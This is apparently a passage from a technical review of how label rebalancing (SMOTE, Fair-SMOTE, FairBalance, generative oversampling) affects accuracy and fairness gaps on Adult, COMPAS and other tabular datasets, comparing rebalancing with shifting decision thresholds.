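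| Training data | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: TPR gap | Adult: FPR gap | COMPAS: balanced accuracy | COMPAS: TPR gap | COMPAS: FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 31.1 | 6.7 | 66.4% | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| SMOTE | 80.4% | 32.6 | 29.3 | 67.0% | 25.2 | 18.4 |
| Reweighing | 76.7% | 1.0 | 11.7 | 64.5% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Fair Oversampling | 79.4% | 6.0 | 2.5 | 66.8% | 2.2 | 2.7 |

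SMOTE raised balanced accuracy on Adult by 10 points but quadrupled the FPR gap. On COMPAS, SMOTE had few examples to add, and the scores changed by at most 3 points. Fair Oversampling raised balanced accuracy on Adult nearly as much as SMOTE did, with much smaller gaps.

Adding Fair Oversampling to ExpGrad, which already enforces fairness, also helped more on Adult than on COMPAS. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.8 to 73.9 percent on Adult but only from 66.4 to 67.0 percent on COMPAS, and the fairness gaps stayed below 4 points throughout. Balancing the labels can therefore recover part of the balanced accuracy that ExpGrad seems to lose on Adult.

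Dablain and colleagues also made the imbalance worse by deleting records from the rarer cells. As positives became scarcer, Fair Oversampling kept its balanced accuracy, but its fairness gaps became less stable, while those of the untreated classifier looked steadier. They suspect that the untreated classifier looked fair because it mostly predicted the more common label.

### Equal labels within each group

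Fair-SMOTE, the method in the last row of the first results table, adds artificial records until every combination of group and label is as large as the largest one. If it were applied to the full Adult dataset, each combination would have 22,732 records, and 92 percent of the records for high-income women would be artificial.

In the method's second step, which Chakraborty and colleagues call situation testing, they train a logistic regression, switch each person's recorded sex, and delete everyone whose prediction changes. On the original data, the prediction changes for 11 percent of the people in Adult and 18 percent in COMPAS. They describe the deleted people as having biased labels, but a changed prediction only shows that the model relies on sex, and the person's label may still be correct.

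The next table compares the original training data with Fair-SMOTE for two other classifiers. The equal opportunity gap is between men and women.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 83% to 78% | 72.5% to 74.5% | 17 to 4 points |
| Adult, support vector machine | 82% to 76% | 65.5% to 75.0% | 24 to 2 points |
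| COMPAS, random forest | 67% to 65% | 65.0% to 63.5% | 18 to 3 points |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 67% to 66% | 66.0% to 64.5% | 15 to 1 points |

Plain accuracy fell more on Adult than on COMPAS, while balanced accuracy rose on Adult and fell slightly on COMPAS. Improving fairness on Adult therefore seems to require a large loss of accuracy under the first measure but no loss under the second.

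The figures for logistic regression on COMPAS are unusable because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that, after Fair-SMOTE, the model has an accuracy of 55 percent, a true positive rate of 62 percent and a false positive rate of 32 percent. Those two rates imply an accuracy between 62 and 68 percent.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that their method achieves fairness without compromising performance. They base this mainly on recall and F1, which both tend to rise on Adult when a classifier selects more people. Accuracy falls by 5 to 10 points.

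*Fair Oversampling Technique using Heterogeneous Clusters* (2023) independently tested Fair-SMOTE without the deletion step, comparing four groups by sex and race, and found a less favourable result. With a logistic regression on Adult, Fair-SMOTE widened the disparity in selection rates from 22 points on the original data to 28, and SMOTE widened it to 41. Fair-SMOTE did narrow the disparity in true positive rates from 18 to 14 points. On COMPAS, Fair-SMOTE reduced the disparity in selection rates from 40 to 13 points, while SMOTE reduced it only to 38.

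### The derivation of FairBalance

In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) asked which weights on the training examples would lead a classifier to satisfy equalized odds. They considered a logistic regression, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. For each group, let W₊ and W₋ be the total weights of its positives and negatives in the training data, and let s₊ and s₋ be their average scores.

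1. Training chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the intercept is zero, which means that the weighted sum of the scores equals the total weight of the positives.
2. Assume that this also holds inside each group. Then W₊s₊ + W₋s₋ = W₊, which rearranges to W₊(1 − s₊) = W₋s₋.
3. Dividing gives W₊ / W₋ = s₋ / (1 − s₊).
4. Equalized odds, applied to average scores, requires s₊ and s₋ to be the same in every group. The right-hand side is then the same in every group, so W₊ / W₋ must be too. Equal weighted label ratios are therefore a necessary condition.
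5. If the ratio is 1:1, the equation in step 2 becomes s₊ + s₋ = 1 in every group. The average odds difference compares half of this sum between groups, so it is zero on the training data.

Without weights, the equation in step 2 is the one Kleinberg and colleagues used to prove that calibration conflicts with equal average scores. Reweighting avoids this conflict by replacing each group's real odds of being positive with artificial ones, but the scores are then calibrated to the weighted data rather than the real population.

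A zero average odds difference is weaker than equalized odds, because opposite gaps in the two rates cancel. The result also assumes correct labels, so it does not cover the problems with arrests in COMPAS and joint tax returns in Adult. Step 2 assumes that the groups' data are independent. With two groups and a separate coefficient for group membership, an unpenalised logistic regression satisfies step 2 anyway, because the derivative for that coefficient is also zero. With four groups by sex and race and only one coefficient for each attribute, it may not. Yu and colleagues extend the argument to other models with an intercept and training errors that average zero, but a random forest's training errors are not guaranteed to average zero.

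Step 3 also divides by 1 − s₊, so the result does not cover a perfect classifier. The condition applies to a single model trained in the normal way. A correction with group-specific thresholds can reach equalized odds without meeting that condition.

### FairBalance on Adult and COMPAS

FairBalance gives each person the weight

size of the group / number of people in the group with the same label

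which makes the labels equal within each group and preserves the group ratio. Yu and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, each time training on a random 70 percent of the people and testing on the rest, with 30 repetitions. On the training data, the average odds difference calculated from scores was at most 2 points on every dataset, as the theory predicts. The next table gives test results for yes-or-no predictions. Each disparity is the largest difference between any two of the four groups by sex and race, in percentage points.

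| Training data | Adult: accuracy | Adult: TPR gap | Adult: average odds | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: TPR gap | COMPAS: average odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 19 | 14 | 67% | 23 | 31 |
| Reweighing | 84% | 17 | 8 | 67% | 11 | 7 |
| Fair-SMOTE, no deletions | 81% | 7 | 5 | 65% | 8 | 9 |
| FairBalance | 81% | 8 | 3 | 66% | 7 | 5 |

Reweighing and FairBalance both remove the base-rate gap from the weighted data and keep the group ratio. They differ only in the class ratio π, so comparing them is one of the cleanest tests of its effect in training. On Adult, moving π from 24 to 50 percent lowered accuracy by 3 points and cut the TPR gap from 17 to 8 points. On COMPAS, where π was already near 50 percent, the two methods give similar weights, and FairBalance lost only 1 point more accuracy than Reweighing.

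The same comparison is possible on three other datasets whose class ratios are known. The last column shows the AUC, the measure of ranking.

| Dataset | Share of the rarer label | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reweighing | Accuracy, FairBalance | AUC, original and FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 12% | 90% | 90% | 84% | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Credit card default | 22% | 81% | 81% | 69% | 0.72 and 0.72 |
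| Adult | 24% | 85% | 84% | 81% | 0.91 and 0.90 |
| German Credit | 30% | 76% | 75% | 72% | 0.79 and 0.78 |
| COMPAS | 45% | 67% | 67% | 66% | 0.72 and 0.72 |

Reweighing never lowered accuracy by more than a point. FairBalance lowered it by 4 to 12 points on the four imbalanced datasets and by 1 point on COMPAS, while the AUC barely changed on any of them. The classifiers ranked people about as well as before, so most of the lost accuracy came from where they set the cutoff between the two predictions.

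Results on credit card default also show that a guarantee about average scores does not ensure fair predictions. FairBalance reduced the disparity in the scores from 8 points to 2 or less, but the TPR gap in the predictions rose from 4 to 17 points and the average odds difference from 6 to 13.

Yu and colleagues also plotted the disparity of an untreated classifier against the largest difference in base rates between groups, with one point for each of the eight datasets. Datasets with a larger difference tended to have larger disparities. The researchers present this as support for their necessary condition, and note that the classifier's accuracy matters too. The plot doesn't show how class imbalance affects disparity, because it measures only differences in base rates between groups. They report no correlation, and eight datasets that differ in many other ways can support only a loose association.

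The researchers tested two methods that delete people's records from the training data. One was the deletion step of Fair-SMOTE, which they tested by itself and together with FairBalance. The other was an older method that deletes the records of people on whom separate models for each group disagree. Neither improved on FairBalance alone.

### Artificial people from generative models

SMOTE can only create new records between existing ones. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, compared it with four models that learn the distribution of a table and draw new rows from it. Two are neural networks, one combines standard statistical distributions, and one (CART) generates each column with a decision tree. The researchers combined each generator with four rules for how many records to add, trained boosted trees without the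 sex column, and tested them on real records.

The table shows their Adult results averaged over the five generators. The paper labels the balanced accuracy column "ROC AUC", but the values are far too low for a ranking measure on Adult and seem to come from yes-or-no predictions. The last column is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Rule for adding people | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Sum of TPR and FPR gaps |
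|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real data only) | 86.8% | 79.8% | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| Equal labels within each sex | 84.4% | 78.4% | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| All four combinations equal | 84.5% | 78.7% | 18.4 | 14.3 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 85.6% | 76.0% | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Women get men's label ratio | 85.7% | 77.1% | 13.7 | 10.3 |

The best rule for fairness adds only high-income women, until 30 percent of women have a high income, as among men. It leaves the labels imbalanced. This takes about 4,500 artificial records on the full dataset, compared with 42,000 to make all four combinations of sex and income equally common. Panagiotou and colleagues suspect that large numbers of unrealistic records degrade the classifier. CART was the only generator that raised balanced accuracy above the level achieved with the real data, to 80.4 and 81.4 percent with the two rules that balance the labels.

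These improvements are much smaller than those from Fair-SMOTE or FairBalance. One likely reason is that the boosted trees did not have sex as an input, so it could affect their predictions only through related features. Their equal opportunity gap was also only 6 points at the start, which left little to remove. The study does not include COMPAS.

### When positives are very rare

*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which both the labels and the groups are far more uneven than in Adult. Its main dataset describes a million applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1 percent are fraudulent, and about 4 percent of the applicants are 50 or older. A logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine trained on the original proportions reached 99 percent accuracy but detected almost no fraud. Equalising the age groups did not help. The fairness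 method LFR also failed on both the original and the age-balanced data, and began to detect fraud only when the researchers balanced the labels.

At this level of imbalance, the class ratio can determine whether a fairness method works at all. Adult is far less imbalanced: one in four examples is positive.

The paper's ordinary classifiers that were trained on balanced data were probably tested on balanced data too, although the test data supposedly had the natural 1.1 percent share of fraud. Their accuracy and precision are each about 76 percent. At the natural share, a classifier with 76 percent accuracy that catches 76 percent of fraud cases would have a precision of about 3 percent. The 2 percent precision for LFR does fit the natural share.

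Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the best degree of rebalancing, from the original proportions to full equality. They adjusted the group ratio, the label ratio and the difference in label ratios between groups. The best values varied widely. Logistic regression did best with the original label ratio, and the random forest with fully balanced labels.

The search used small test sets of 1,000 people, each of which would contain about 11 frauds. Most classifiers flagged older and younger applicants at nearly equal rates on these sets. On a test set of 100,000, the ratio of the two rates fell to between 0.51 and 0.58 for the four ordinary classifiers, well outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range that the researchers consider acceptable. They call the deterioration expected, but it suggests that the search had mostly fitted noise.

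### Rebalancing as a change of threshold

The main objection to rebalancing is that it distorts the predicted probabilities, and that moving the threshold would have the same effect. If a model otherwise estimates probabilities perfectly, weighting positives k times as much as negatives in training multiplies everyone's predicted odds of being positive by k. On Adult, giving the two labels equal total weight requires k = 3.18, so someone whose true probability of a high income is 24 percent gets a score of 50 percent. Selecting everyone above 0.50 on the rebalanced scores is therefore the same as selecting everyone above 0.24 on the original scores, and 0.24 is the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy on Adult.

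The next table shows the thresholds on the true probabilities that are equivalent to each set of weights, assuming the model can use sex. In COMPAS, the positive label is no rearrest.

| Weights | Adult: men | Adult: women | COMPAS: men | COMPAS: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels equal overall | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sex and label independent | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
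| Labels equal within each sex | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Balancing the labels within each sex moves the threshold for women in Adult from 0.50 to 0.11. Many of the women newly predicted to have a high income actually have a low one, which lowers plain accuracy. In COMPAS no threshold moves by more than 0.14, so fewer predictions change and accuracy falls less. Real models estimate probabilities imperfectly, and changing the weights can also change how they rank people, but the nearly constant AUCs in the FairBalance experiments suggest that the change in ranking was small.

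Medical researchers have tested the objection more directly, because doctors often need the probability itself. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes experiments in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE made logistic regressions strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. These methods did not improve the AUC, and changing the threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error just as well. The review also cites a study of 1,566 prediction models built from health records, in which resampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks.

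*Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-ran a range of published clinical prediction tasks and found that resampling often worsened the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, even when the AUC stayed the same. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, warns of the same problem in tree ensembles such as random forests, and advises recalibrating the scores after resampling if anyone will use them as probabilities. Recalibration undoes most of the shift in scores that resampling causes, so a user who still wants the extra positive predictions has to lower the threshold anyway.

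Equalizing the labels within each group has the same effect as using a different threshold for each group, which a user could also set directly. Cruz and Hardt found that adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other method they tested, so setting thresholds directly is a serious alternative to rebalancing. Rebalancing has a practical advantage where the law or missing records prevent a classifier from using the protected attribute when making predictions, since the weights need that attribute only during training. However, the gains were small when boosted trees did not have sex as an input, which suggests that rebalancing may also achieve less in that situation.

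None of the rebalancing experiments on Adult and COMPAS described here includes the obvious control, which is to train on the original data and adjust the decision threshold until the classifier selects as many people as the rebalanced one. If the two classifiers then had the same accuracy and fairness gaps, the training ratio would have had no effect on these results beyond changing how many people are selected.
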